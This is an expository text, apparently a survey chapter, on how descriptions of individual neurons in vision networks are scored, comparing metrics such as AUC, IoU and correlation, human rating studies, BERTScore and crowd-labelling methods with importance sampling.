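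### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failures have the same cause, as shown by a unit that activates on exactly the images labeled with its concept. If the unit is active on 100 of 100,000 images, or 0.1%, doubling the number of labeled images brings the total to 200, including 100 that do not activate the unit.

All the active images have a label, and so do 100 of the 99,900 inactive ones. Each active image therefore ties with those 100, and every tie costs AUC half a pair:

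AUC = 1 − ½ · 100/99,900 ≈ 0.9995

Half of the images that fit the description now leave the unit inactive, and AUC has fallen by 0.0005, which is too little to count. (The published simulation gives 0.0008, also below the mark.) Over the same change, IoU falls from 1 to 100/200, or 0.5. For a unit with activation frequency γ, the correlation after doubling is

√( (1 − 2γ) / (2 · (1 − γ)) )

which is 0.71 here. On the rescaled range, this is a fall of about 0.147.

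Inverse AUC has the same problem when labels are missing. Of the 100 active images, 50 keep their labels. The other 50 are now among the 99,950 unlabelled images but activate the unit just as strongly, so each labelled image ties with them:

inverse AUC = 1 − ½ · 50/99,950 ≈ 0.99975

The description now misses half of the images that activate the unit, but the score falls by only 0.00025. MAD also barely changes, because the average activation on labelled images is still 1 and the average on the others rises from 0 to 50/99,950, or about 0.0005.

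For a perfect unit, AUC falls by γ/(2(1 − γ)) and inverse AUC falls by γ/(2(2 − γ)). Both drops approach zero as γ does.

| Activation frequency | Fall in AUC, labels doubled | Fall in inverse AUC, labels halved | Fall in IoU, either test | Correlation, labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.0051 | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

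AUC falls by less than 0.001 once the frequency is below about 0.2%, and inverse AUC does so below about 0.4%. This also explains the many entries of 60% in the results for perfect units. Those metrics succeed at the three higher frequencies out of five and fail at the two lower ones, so a different choice of frequencies would have given a different percentage.

The metrics divide the mistakes by different quantities. AUC divides the stray labels by the number of inactive images, which is very large when the concept is rare. IoU divides by the number of images that activate the unit or fit the description. Correlation uses all the images, but it also divides by the standard deviations of the two vectors, which shrink as the concept gets rarer, so the effect of rarity cancels out.

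Such small differences can put descriptions in the wrong order. Suppose one description of a unit fits 99 of the 100 active images and nothing else, while another fits all 100 and also 900 inactive images. The first has an AUC of 0.995 and the second has 0.9955, so the second ranks higher even though nine in ten of the images it fits are inactive. Their IoUs are 0.99 and 0.10. Inverse AUC can rank a description that is too narrow above a better one. It gives 0.9995 to a description that fits only 10 of the 100 active images, and 0.995 to one that fits all 100 plus a single inactive image. The minimum coverage that Bykov and colleagues set for INVERT helps prevent the most extreme errors of this kind.

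The 0.001 threshold can be criticized as arbitrary, since AUC does fall slightly in the ideal case, and changing the threshold does affect the results for some metrics. At 0.0001, balanced accuracy would pass both tests on the ViT-B-16 output units, and AUC's share on extra labels would rise from 29% to 85%. Tripling the labels instead of doubling them also raises balanced accuracy's share, from 24% to 64%. But whatever the threshold, AUC fails if the concept is rare enough. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter definition, under which a metric passes if a single threshold above 0 works at every activation frequency. For perfect units, F1 meets this definition with any threshold below 1/3. The stricter definition matters especially for sparse autoencoder features, which are often active on very few inputs.

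Oikarinen and colleagues see their results as consistent with the common view that AUC is a poor choice for rare classes and AUPRC a good one. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute that view in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that AUC weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those with high scores, which few other cases exceed. They think the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the class is.

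AUC is still unsuitable for scoring descriptions, but their argument changes the reason. In the example, the 100 stray images are 0.1% of the inactive images and 50% of the images that fit the description. Someone who reads "dog" wants to know whether pictures of dogs activate the unit, so the 50% is the relevant figure. The rarity of the concept only widens the gap between the two percentages.

If a unit responds to one common thing and one rare thing, a search by AUPRC might favour descriptions of the common one. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of cases, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, and repeatedly chose the change in a model's scores that most improved the overall AUPRC. The scores improved mainly for the group with more positives, and in one version of the experiment they got worse for the other. Their experiments concern fairness between groups of people, though,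 so applying the result to units is a guess.

### The two borderline metrics

WPMI, or weighted pointwise mutual information, adds up the following over all images that activate the unit:

log c_i − λ · log(mean of c)

The first term is high if the active images have the concept. The second penalises common concepts, with λ as its weight, as in MILAN's formula. For a unit that matches its concept perfectly, doubling the number of images labelled with the concept leaves the first term unchanged and doubles the mean of c, so each active image contributes λ · log 2 less to the score. If λ is close to 0, this reduction nearly disappears and WPMI misses overly broad descriptions, as recall does.

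The experimenters chose λ and the activation cut-off separately for each setting, using a small set of validation units. In the extra-labels test, the WPMI score then fell for none of the units in three settings and for more than 99% of them in three others. They advise against using WPMI because researchers studying hidden units have no known answers to use in choosing λ.

Inverse AUPRC has trouble with common concepts instead of rare ones. It lowers a cut-off through the activations and tracks how many of the images above it have the concept. For a perfect unit with doubled labels, the active images come first. They all have labels and make up half of the labelled images. The remaining images come next, all at once, and the labelled share of the whole dataset is 2γ. The score is

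½ · 1 + ½ · 2γ = ½ + γ

so it falls by ½ − γ. For a concept present on 0.1% of images, that is nearly one half. At 49.9%, the fall is 0.001, exactly at the threshold, and random variation decides the result. Among the real units, inverse AUPRC did worst on CUB200, where the concepts are common. On extra labels, it fell on only 73.8% of the CLIP probes.

### Mistakes in real descriptions

Real descriptions contain errors like the ones in these tests. One common mistake is to leave out a context. If a unit is active only on flying birds, "bird" is too broad, just as "grass" was too broad for the unit that was active only when an animal was nearby. Another is to name something that all the most activating images share. A unit that detects surfboards may have the sea in every one of its top images, so "sea" would have a recall of 1 on those images, even though the unit is inactive on images of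 an empty sea. Both mistakes make the description too broad, so recall and AUC often miss them.

Descriptions of polysemantic units are often too narrow because they name only one of several meanings. "Dog faces", for example, was too narrow for the unit that also responds to cupcakes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a unit that responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different parts of its activation range. A description that mentions only windmills can still have high precision if windmills activate the unit.

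Such units are not rare. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa et al., 2023) cites an earlier finding that 31% of units have unrelated meanings at their highest activations alone. The 2024 work found that only 15% of the units inspected across the whole activation range had a single meaning throughout. These counts are rough because they come from people reading automatically generated labels, but they suggest that metrics that miss narrow descriptions will often give high scores to incomplete ones.

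A description can also be too broad and too narrow at once. If a unit responds to flying birds and toy kites, "bird" is too broad because it includes birds that aren't flying, and too narrow because it excludes kites. Neither test covers this case directly, but a metric that misses each mistake on its own will usually miss them together.

### Combining two metrics

Two metrics that fail different tests can pass both when combined. The best-known example is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Oikarinen and colleagues took the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC. For a perfect unit with a rare concept, doubling the labels leaves AUC near 1 but lowers inverse AUC to 0.75, so the harmonic mean falls to 0.86. Halving the labels lowers AUC instead, and the harmonic mean again falls to 0.86. This combination passed both tests on the ViT-B-16 output units, but on the hidden units of ResNet-50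 it narrowly failed the missing-labels test, at 89.1%. Recall combined with AUC scored under 20% on the extra-labels test in both settings, because neither metric detects overly broad descriptions.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, argue independently for measuring both sides. They consider it only half the job to find a stimulus that activates a neuron in most cases, and want researchers to check its response to other stimuli too. (They call the first half recall and the second precision, the reverse of the names used here.)

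Researchers still combine metrics that fail the same test. *LINE* (2026), which presents a new description method, uses inverse AUC and MAD as complementary measures, though both miss descriptions that are too narrow. Both are popular with generated images, where images not labelled with a concept may still show it, so a metric has to work despite missing labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) acknowledges that a high average activation on generated images does not show that a unit is specific to them. It therefore adds inverse AUC and a correlation with predicted activations. The correlation can reveal a description that is too narrow. The crowd study in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses correlation because it passes both tests.

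### What a pass does not guarantee

Oikarinen and colleagues present passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be good.

Random changes may not resemble real mistakes. An overly broad description, such as "dog" instead of "terrier", adds images of other dogs, which may activate the unit weakly, rather than random images. To check whether this matters, the experimenters repeated the tests on ViT-B-16 with real categories from WordNet. For the 1,000 single-class units, they replaced the class with the smallest broader category. For 400 units representing broader categories, they replaced the category with its largest subcategory.

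They call the results essentially identical, and the same five metrics passed, but the percentages of some failing metrics changed considerably. On extra labels, balanced accuracy rose from 0% to 64.5% and AUC from 17.5% to 52.1%. One likely reason is that a broader category can contain many classes, so it adds far more labels than doubling does. On missing labels, IoU fell from 96.8% to 91.6%, just above the pass mark. The check covers one network and uses categories from a dictionary, which are tidier than free text.

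A metric can also do worse on a real narrow description than on one narrowed by removing labels at random. For example, a unit might have an activation of 10 on 100 pictures of Siamese cats, 6 on 100 pictures of other cats and 0 on 99,800 other pictures. MAD is about 8 for "cat" and about 10 for "Siamese cat", so the incomplete description gets the higher score. Removing half of the "cat" labels at random would leave MAD almost unchanged. Correlation ranks the two descriptions correctly, at 0.97 for "cat" and 0.86 for "Siamese cat".

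A second limitation is that both tests start from a correct description and so reveal little about how a metric treats a bad one. IoU can rise when a bad description becomes even broader. From the formulas in Oikarinen and colleagues, random extra labels raise IoU on average whenever

b/d > IoU

where b is the number of active images that do not fit the description and d is the number of images that neither activate the unit nor fit. With a strict cut-off, b/d is tiny and the problem hardly arises. But suppose a unit is active on a random half of the images. A concept present on 10% of them has an IoU of about 0.09, and one present on 95% has an IoU of about 0.49, though neither has anything to do with the unit. Correlation would be about 0 for both.

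La Rosa and colleagues ran into this effect when they searched for labels over the whole activation range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* reports that, for activations that carry no information, the search settles on "default labels", which are present in almost all samples. In a ResNet18, this happened for 93% of the lowest activation ranges, where activations are close to zero. They treated a default label as a sign that the unit does not recognise anything specific in that range, and reading the label as a description would be misleading.

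Cosine similarity passes both tests, but the tests change only the concept vector, so they can't detect that the score also changes when we add a constant to the activations. If we add 1 to every activation of the perfect unit from before, which is active on 100 of 100,000 images, the correct description's cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.06, while a description that fits every image scores 0.9995. Yet the unit still distinguishes the same images, and the next layer can cancel the added constant by adjusting its bias, the fixed number it adds to its inputs.

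Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on the concept bottleneck model by adding 1 to all activations. They measured how reliably each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. In their table, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other metric's result changed. (Their text instead gives the drop as 99.07% to 0.93%.) Hidden channels pooled by averaging often have an average activation well above 0, so the problem can arise without anyone adding a constant. On a later poster, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation, AUPRC, F1 and IoU, but not cosine similarity.

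## Human ratings of the most activating images

A simple way to check a description is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues think this may be the most common kind of evaluation. Most of the raters come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents each. In a second design, used to evaluate MILAN, people write their own descriptions of the top images, and the experimenters compare these with the automatic description.

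### Asking whether a description fits

In the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues, the same workers wrote the descriptions and judged them. Each worker looked at a unit's top 60 images, named what they had in common, marked the ones that did not fit the name, and sorted the name into one of six types, from simple colours to whole scenes. The worker also had to reject three planted images that activated the unit very weakly. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a name that fitted more than 75% of their images. But a worker who writes "animal" has fewer images to mark than one who writes "dog", so vague names get high scores. The planted images do little to prevent this, because "animal" excludes a planted picture of a car just as well as "dog" does.

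Bau and colleagues separated writing the descriptions from judging them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure in more detail. Three people each wrote a phrase for every unit of an AlexNet trained on places and stated how confident they were. The experimenters kept the most common phrase, or the one whose writer was most confident if the writers disagreed, and asked raters whether it was valid. For units whose phrase was judged valid, raters then compared both the human phrase and Network Dissection's label with the 15 highlighted patches, without knowing which was which.

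| Convolutional layer | Units that passed | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The human phrases give a realistic upper limit for the labels, because raters accepted well under 100% of even the human phrases. The comparison also favors the human phrases, since the experimenters dropped every unit whose human phrase had failed the first check. The gap between human phrases and labels was widest for textures. In the last layer, raters accepted 96% of the human phrases for texture units and 39% of the labels. For the 21 units that responded to whole scenes, raters accepted 86% of the labels and 81% of the human phrases.

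In one of two tests of CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng had two evaluators judge 500 random units, 50 from each of five layers in a ResNet-18 and five in a ResNet-50. The evaluators looked at each unit's ten most activating images and said whether the description matched the set, answering yes (1), maybe (0.5) or no (0). The mean score was 0.655, and layer means ranged from 0.41 to 0.815. The evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the units, and one said yes and the other no for only 2.4%.

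In the second test, three crowd workers rated the description of each unit on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, for up to 200 units per layer. The mean was 3.57. For ten units in each layer, the experimenters replaced the description with a random word, and these words averaged 2.61. Random words are wrong for nearly every unit and should score close to 1, so the bottom of the scale was in effect 2.61. Measured from there, the real descriptions covered only 40% of the distance to a perfect 5, which is a weaker result than it appears from the mean alone.

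*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), the paper on Describe-and-Dissect, adds a check for careless answers. Raters see ten images and rate each rival description on the same five-point scale, in response to the question: "Does description accurately describe most of the above 10 images?" They then pick the best description, and the experimenters discard the response if the pick was not among the descriptions that the rater scored highest.

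The same paper points out that how activations are pooled to choose the images can favour one method. Its raters saw the images with the highest average activation, as CLIP-Dissect selects them, but images with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

Human raters understand synonyms, so they will accept "couch" for images of sofas, which a program that looks for an exact match would reject. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention* (2022) had raters judge descriptions against 15 images with highlighted patches, and found that they generally gave higher scores than its automatic measure because they accepted synonyms.

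### Why these ratings measure only recall

All of these scores depend only on images that strongly activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues show that such scores measure recall, B/A. Images outside the top set affect neither A nor B, so nobody needs to rate them.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, of which 4,000 show animals, including 500 that show dogs, and a unit is active on exactly the dog images. Its ten most activating images all show dogs, so "dog" and "animal" both fit all ten. Over the whole dataset, "dog" has a precision of 1 and "animal" has a precision of 500/4,000, or 0.125. Raters never see the 3,500 images of other animals, which would show them that "animal" is too broad. Recall fails the extra labels test for the same reason, because it also ignores images on which the unit is inactive.

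Even recall is measured only at the top of the activation range. If the unit also responded to cupcakes, but less strongly than to dogs, "dog" would still fit all ten images. Oikarinen and Weng looked further down the range by sampling images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the units that CLIP-Dissect rated most interpretable. The descriptions mostly fitted the images from the top 0.1%, but many images from the wider ranges were only loosely related to the descriptions.

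Some of that mismatch is unavoidable. Each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the validation images, so even for a unit that detects one class perfectly, most of the top 1% must be images of other classes. Descriptions of colours, which appear in many more images, matched better.

Researchers accepted these limits because rating the other images costs too much. In the CLIP-Dissect crowd study, a rater earned 5 cents for judging one set of ten images, so three raters cost 15 cents per description. At the same rate, showing them all 50,000 validation images in sets of ten would cost $750 per description, or $150,000 for 200 units. (A later crowd study, *Beyond Top Activations*, does collect labels for weakly activating images.)

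Human ratings can show for 15 cents that a description is bad, because a description that does not fit the top ten images is wrong about the unit's strongest activations. A high rating is much weaker evidence that a description is good, because "dog" and "animal" can both get one for the same images.

Ratings of top images also can't reveal what is wrong with an automatic score that uses the same images. Oikarinen and Weng used their first test to choose a cut-off for CLIP-Dissect's own similarity score, and they call units above it interpretable. Descriptions above the cut-off had a mean rating of 0.75, and those below it 0.53. By this standard, 69.7% of the units in the ResNet-18 and 77.8% in the ResNet-50 were interpretable. The similarity score does predict the ratings, but it depends on only the 100 most activating images, so the score and the ratings can be wrong in the same way.

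### Asking for a specific description, or the best one

Experimenters can reduce the advantage of broad descriptions by telling raters to mark them down. In the first CLIP-Dissect test, evaluators were instructed to answer "maybe" if a description was accurate but too generic. For ten pictures of dogs, "animal" would then get 0.5 and "dog" would get 1.

However, the evaluator has to guess from ten images how specific the unit is. If golden retrievers activate a dog unit slightly more than other dogs do, all ten images may show golden retrievers. The evaluator would then give "golden retriever" full marks and judge the correct description, "dog", too generic. Including images from further down the activation range would make this mistake less likely.

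Raters can also choose between rival descriptions. In FALCON's study, as Kopf and colleagues describe it, participants saw images with high and low activations and picked the best description from those of several methods. Given ten pictures of dogs, most people would presumably choose "dog" over "animal". But a forced choice can only help if one of the rivals is both more specific and correct. If the options are "animal", "mammal" and "living thing", the winner will still be too broad. The result is also relative, so a method can win most comparisons against weak rivals and still describe units badly.

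The images with low activations could make a bigger difference, because they can show raters something that fits the description but doesn't activate the unit. How much they help depends on how the experimenter picks them. In the example above, about 37% of the inactive images show animals. Ten inactive images drawn at random would include at least one animal 99% of the time, and a rater could see that "animal" is wrong. If the experimenter instead picks the ten images with the lowest activations, and the unit responds faintly to all animals, the images may show only cars and furniture, and "animal" would again look as good as "dog".

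### Comparing with descriptions written by people

For MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks, including classifiers and image generators. Workers who had passed a short test saw the 15 images that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted. The researchers asked them to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" in one sentence and warned them that the regions might show several different things. Three workers described each unit, and each earned 8 cents per description, for a total of roughly $4,800.

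The experimenters compared automatic descriptions with these reference texts by BERTScore. A language model first turns every word in both texts into a vector that depends on the word's context. Each word in the automatic text then gets its cosine similarity to the closest word in the reference, and P is the average of these values. R is the same average taken over the words of the reference. The score is

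BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

The formula looks like F1, but P and R here measure how similar two texts are and don't involve activations. Because the score compares meanings as well as spellings, "couch" can score high against "sofa".

To test MILAN on new networks, the experimenters trained it on the annotations for all networks but one and scored it on the network left out. They compared it with ordinary captioning (MILAN without its preference for specific descriptions), with Network Dissection, and with Compositional Explanations, a method by Mu and Andreas (2020) that produces logical formulas such as "water OR river". The last column gives the average BERTScore between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

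| Network and training images | MILAN | Captioning | Network Dissection | Compositional Explanations | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

MILAN's descriptions agree with people's better than people's agree with each other, but this hardly shows that MILAN describes units better than people do. It was trained on the same kind of annotations, and its descriptions are shorter (an average of 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people's) and use a much smaller vocabulary. A short, conventional phrase can be fairly close to several people's descriptions at once.

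The low agreement between people is a serious problem for a method that needs a single correct description of each unit. For one AlexNet unit, the three workers wrote "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three may fit the 15 images, but they lead to different predictions about how the unit responds to a picture of a bicycle wheel. BERTScore can't show which prediction is right, because it doesn't use the unit's activations.

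The score also depends on how a description is written. Compositional Explanations scored almost 0. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* attributes this partly to the method's complex formulas and partly to its smaller vocabulary. A formula can predict a unit's activations well even if it doesn't resemble anything a worker would write.

Reference texts can also be wrong about the unit, because their writers see only the top images. Oikarinen and Weng discuss a unit in the first layer of a ResNet-152 that CLIP-Dissect labelled "underwater". They think it probably responds to blue, and note that the human annotators made the same mistake as CLIP-Dissect. Comparing descriptions with the annotators' text would therefore score "underwater" above "blue". Kopf and colleagues object to reference texts on similar grounds.

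Small differences in BERTScore are also hard to interpret. *DeViL* (2023) trains a new description method on the MILAN annotations and reports an average BERTScore of 0.382, against 0.381 for the captioning model ClipCap and 0.362 for MILAN. The paper argues that even small differences can rank methods reliably, and adds that other text measures separate its method from ClipCap more clearly. But all these measures compare wording, so they give little evidence of which method better predicts activations.

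Reference texts have some advantages over ratings. The workers who write them never see a suggested phrase, so they can't just agree with it, as some raters apparently did with random words. Researchers can also reuse the texts to score any later method, as *DeViL* did, while every new description needs new ratings.

Comparing descriptions with reference texts can penalise vagueness. MILAN described one unit as "similar color patterns" where a person had written "sea life". Raters might well accept MILAN's phrase for 15 underwater pictures, but it has little in common with the reference.

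Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison mainly a sanity check on MILAN's trained models, and say the real test of such a tool is whether it gives people insights they can act on. The design works as a sanity check because it shows whether a model trained on people's descriptions can produce similar ones for a network it has not seen.

### The interpretability illusion

A neuron's top examples can look so consistent that people see a simple meaning where there is none. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this in the language model BERT and called it an "interpretability illusion". A neuron's top sentences had one obvious theme in one collection of texts and a different theme in another. Raters who saw only the first set could correctly name a theme that fitted every sentence and still be wrong about the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the collections, each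 of which covers only a narrow range of possible sentences.

Something similar can happen in vision networks within a single dataset. Zhou, Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's units with random mixtures and compared the best single unit for each of five concepts with the best mixture. For most of the concepts, the single unit had both the more convincing top patches and the higher IoU. For heads, however, the mixture's top patches looked highly consistent even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the single unit's. Raters who saw only those patches would probably have accepted "head". One example can't show how often such cases occur, but it suggests that looking at top images from a second dataset may not be enough, because here the mismatch was already present among less activating images in the first.

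### Predicting activations without a description

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to predict activations without giving them any text. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that hardly activated it, then decided which of two new images would activate it more. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the score as approximately an AUC because it is the share of pairs that people ordered correctly.

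This task measures how well people can understand a unit from example images. It doesn't use the unit's description, so a unit can be easy to predict and still have a bad description. To test the description, an experimenter could show it to participants in place of the example images. In the dog example, "dog" would then score 1 on random pairs of one active and one inactive image, while "animal" would score about 0.82, because people would have to guess whenever the inactive image showed another animal. The difference would be much smaller if the broader description added only rare images, which is a general weakness of AUC.

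## Human labels across the whole range of activations

Raters have to see animals that leave a dog unit inactive to find out that "animal" is too broad a description of it. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng had crowd workers label such images too. Each worker saw a description with 15 images and selected those that showed what it named, without judging the unit itself. The answers formed the concept vector, and the description's score was the correlation between that vector and the activation vector.

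Labelling a whole probing dataset this way costs too much. Labelling a set of 15 images costs 6 cents, including a 1-cent fee to Amazon, so each label costs $0.004. Three labels for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost $600 per description. The study scored 1,000 descriptions for $2,160 by having three people label only 180 images for each one. A random sample that small will usually contain no example of a rare concept, and a few wrong answers can outnumber the correct ones.

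*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller first version of the study, with 90 images and two raters per description, which cost $720. It estimates that its techniques cut the cost by a factor of 150. *Beyond Top Activations* gives a factor of about 40.

### Which images to show

A single ImageNet class makes up 50 of the 50,000 validation images. A random sample of 180 images includes none of them 84% of the time. The concept vector is then all zeros, so the correlation is undefined.

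A sample that happens to catch one of the 50 is little better. For a concept present on a share ρ of the images,

correlation = z · √(ρ / (1 − ρ))

where z is the average activation on images with the concept, measured in standard deviations above the overall average. The square root is 0.032 for the true share of 1 in 1,000, but 0.075 for a sample with 1 in 180. The estimated correlation is then more than twice too high, even if the one image is perfectly typical.

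The experimenters instead used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. To see which images are informative, write the correlation as an average over all images of the product

h_i = ((a_i − mean of a) / σ_a) · ((c_i − mean of c) / σ_c)

For the ImageNet class, the second factor is about 32 on an image with the concept and about −0.03 on any other, so at equal activation an image with the concept contributes 1,000 times as much. The most efficient method is to draw each image with probability proportional to the absolute value of h_i. If every h_i were positive, each corrected draw would give the same number, so one image would be enough.

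Nobody can do this, because h_i depends on the labels that the raters have yet to provide. The experimenters replaced the unknown c_i with an estimate from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that estimates how well a text fits an image. They drew image i with probability

q_i = 0.8 · s_i + 0.2 · (1/n)

where s_i is proportional to the size of h_i according to SigLIP, and n is the number of images. The first term favours images that seem to fit the description and strongly activate the unit. It also favours many images that seem to fit and leave the unit inactive, which are the ones that expose a description as too broad. The second term leaves some chance for images that SigLIP misjudged.

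The correction weights each image by its chance of being drawn in a random sample divided by its actual chance of being drawn. Suppose the 50 images with the concept together get 10% of the draws instead of 0.1%. About 18 of the 180 images drawn then have the concept, so without the correction we would estimate that 10% of the dataset has it. Each of these 18 images gets a weight of 0.1/10, or 0.01, and each of the others gets 99.9/90, or 1.11. The weighted share of images with the concept is 18 · 0.01/180 = 0.001, which matches the true share of 0.1%. Because of the 0.2 in the formula, no image can have a weight above 5.

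If the labels are correct, the weighted share is right on average, however inaccurate SigLIP's guesses are. The correlation is only approximately right on average because its formula divides by a standard deviation that is also estimated from the sample, but this error shrinks as the sample grows.

Bad guesses make the estimate less precise. The experimenters simulated the procedure on all 2,048 neurons in the last block of a ResNet-50, using ImageNet labels as the truth. They measured the error in each estimated correlation as a percentage of the true correlation. For the 1,059 neurons whose concept SigLIP detected almost perfectly, 180 images chosen with this procedure gave an average error of 9%, against 68% for random images. For the 217 neurons whose concept SigLIP detected hardly better than chance, the error was 27% with either method. Over all neurons, the procedure needed about one-thirteenth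 as many images as random sampling for the same accuracy.

Drawing images in proportion to the square of their standardised activation, without SigLIP or any other model of the concept, was less accurate than sampling with SigLIP but still much better than random sampling.

### What wrong answers do to a rare concept

In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues compared workers' answers with ImageNet's labels for five neurons and found that 13% of the answers were wrong. Suppose a worker with this error rate labels all 50,000 images for a concept that appears in 50 of them. The worker says yes correctly for about 44 images and incorrectly for about 6,500, so more than 99% of the yes answers are wrong. A unit active on exactly the right 50 images would have a correlation of 0.07 with these labels instead of 1.

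The 2026 study ran the same check on ten neurons and found an error rate of 23%. At that rate, the majority vote of three workers is wrong 13% of the time, so three workers in 2026 were no more accurate than a single worker in the example.

The problem remains when SigLIP is used to choose the images, because the correction gives the most weight to ordinary images, where nearly every "yes" answer is a mistake. In the weighting example, one wrong "yes" on an ordinary image counts as much as 111 correct ones. With a single rater and a 23% error rate, the estimated share of images with the concept would be about 23% instead of 0.1%.

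The real effect is probably smaller, because these calculations assume that people are equally likely to be wrong about every image. Many people might mistake a salamander for a lizard, but few would mistake a teapot for one. Some of the 23% may not be mistakes, since ImageNet gives each image only one class and some of its labels are wrong.

### Weighing the votes

The study's remedy is to treat the raters' answers as evidence and work out how likely it is that the image really has the concept. If k of m raters say yes and each rater is wrong with probability η, the chance of these answers is

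L₁ = (1 − η)^k · η^(m − k) if the image has the concept

L₀ = η^k · (1 − η)^(m − k) if it does not

Bayes' rule combines them with a prior β, the probability that the image has the concept before anyone has looked at it:

c_i = L₁ · β / (L₁ · β + L₀ · (1 − β))

The 2025 version used a prior of 0.01. With two raters who both say yes and an error rate of 13%, L₁ is 0.87², or 0.757, and L₀ is 0.13², or 0.017. The probability that the image contains the concept is 0.00757/(0.00757 + 0.01673), or 0.31. Even after two yes votes, the image more likely lacks the concept, because images without it are much more common. Averaging and majority voting would both set c_i to 1.

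The 2026 version used a prior of 0.05, three raters and an error rate of 23%, which gives these concept values:

| Yes votes | Average | Majority vote | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

Bayes' rule mainly gives less weight to split votes. Two yes votes out of three count for less than a quarter as much as three out of three, whereas a majority vote treats them as equal. The choice of prior makes little difference, and values between 0.02 and 0.2 all did well in tests. A higher prior mostly multiplies all the small probabilities by about the same factor, which doesn't affect a correlation.

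Descriptions of rare concepts still score low. If three raters labelled all 50,000 images for the unit that is active on exactly the right 50, its correlation with the labels would be 0.07 using averaged or majority votes and 0.12 using Bayes' rule. If the concept were on 5% of the images instead, Bayes' rule would give 0.58. Under this model of errors, the raters' mistakes alone can make a specific description score far below a broad one, even when both are perfect.

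The experimenters also tried a different prior for each image, using SigLIP's estimate of how likely the image is to fit the description. This makes the score a mixture of human and automatic judgement. They compared this prior with a uniform one, which is the same for every image, on the ten neurons used to measure the error rate, for which they had collected nine ratings on each of 600 images. With three ratings on each of 180 images, as in the main study, they expected the estimated correlation to be off by about 25% with the uniform prior and about 20% with SigLIP's.

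Importance sampling and Bayes' rule work best together. In a simulation with 23% wrong answers, Bayes' rule with randomly chosen images needed 25 times as many ratings as the combination to reach the same accuracy, and majority voting with randomly chosen images needed 40 times as many.

The formula also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If all three raters mistake a salamander for a lizard, the formula gives it the same value as a real lizard with three yes votes. The experimenters tried a version in which the error rate varies from image to image, but it did slightly worse. They suspect that even nine ratings are too few to tell which images are difficult.

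### Which descriptions scored best

The main study covered 100 random neurons from the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 from the last layer of a ViT-B-16, both trained on ImageNet. The experimenters used automatic scores from SigLIP to choose five methods to compare. They limited Linear Explanations and INVERT to one concept per neuron so that neither could score higher just by using a longer formula. The table gives the mean correlation over 100 neurons, with its standard error.

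| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.102 ± 0.012 | 0.245 ± 0.021 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.093 ± 0.014 | 0.157 ± 0.017 |
| INVERT | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.147 ± 0.005 | 0.064 ± 0.014 | 0.117 ± 0.020 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.013 | 0.090 ± 0.015 |
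| MAIA | 0.088 ± 0.010 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.126 ± 0.017 |

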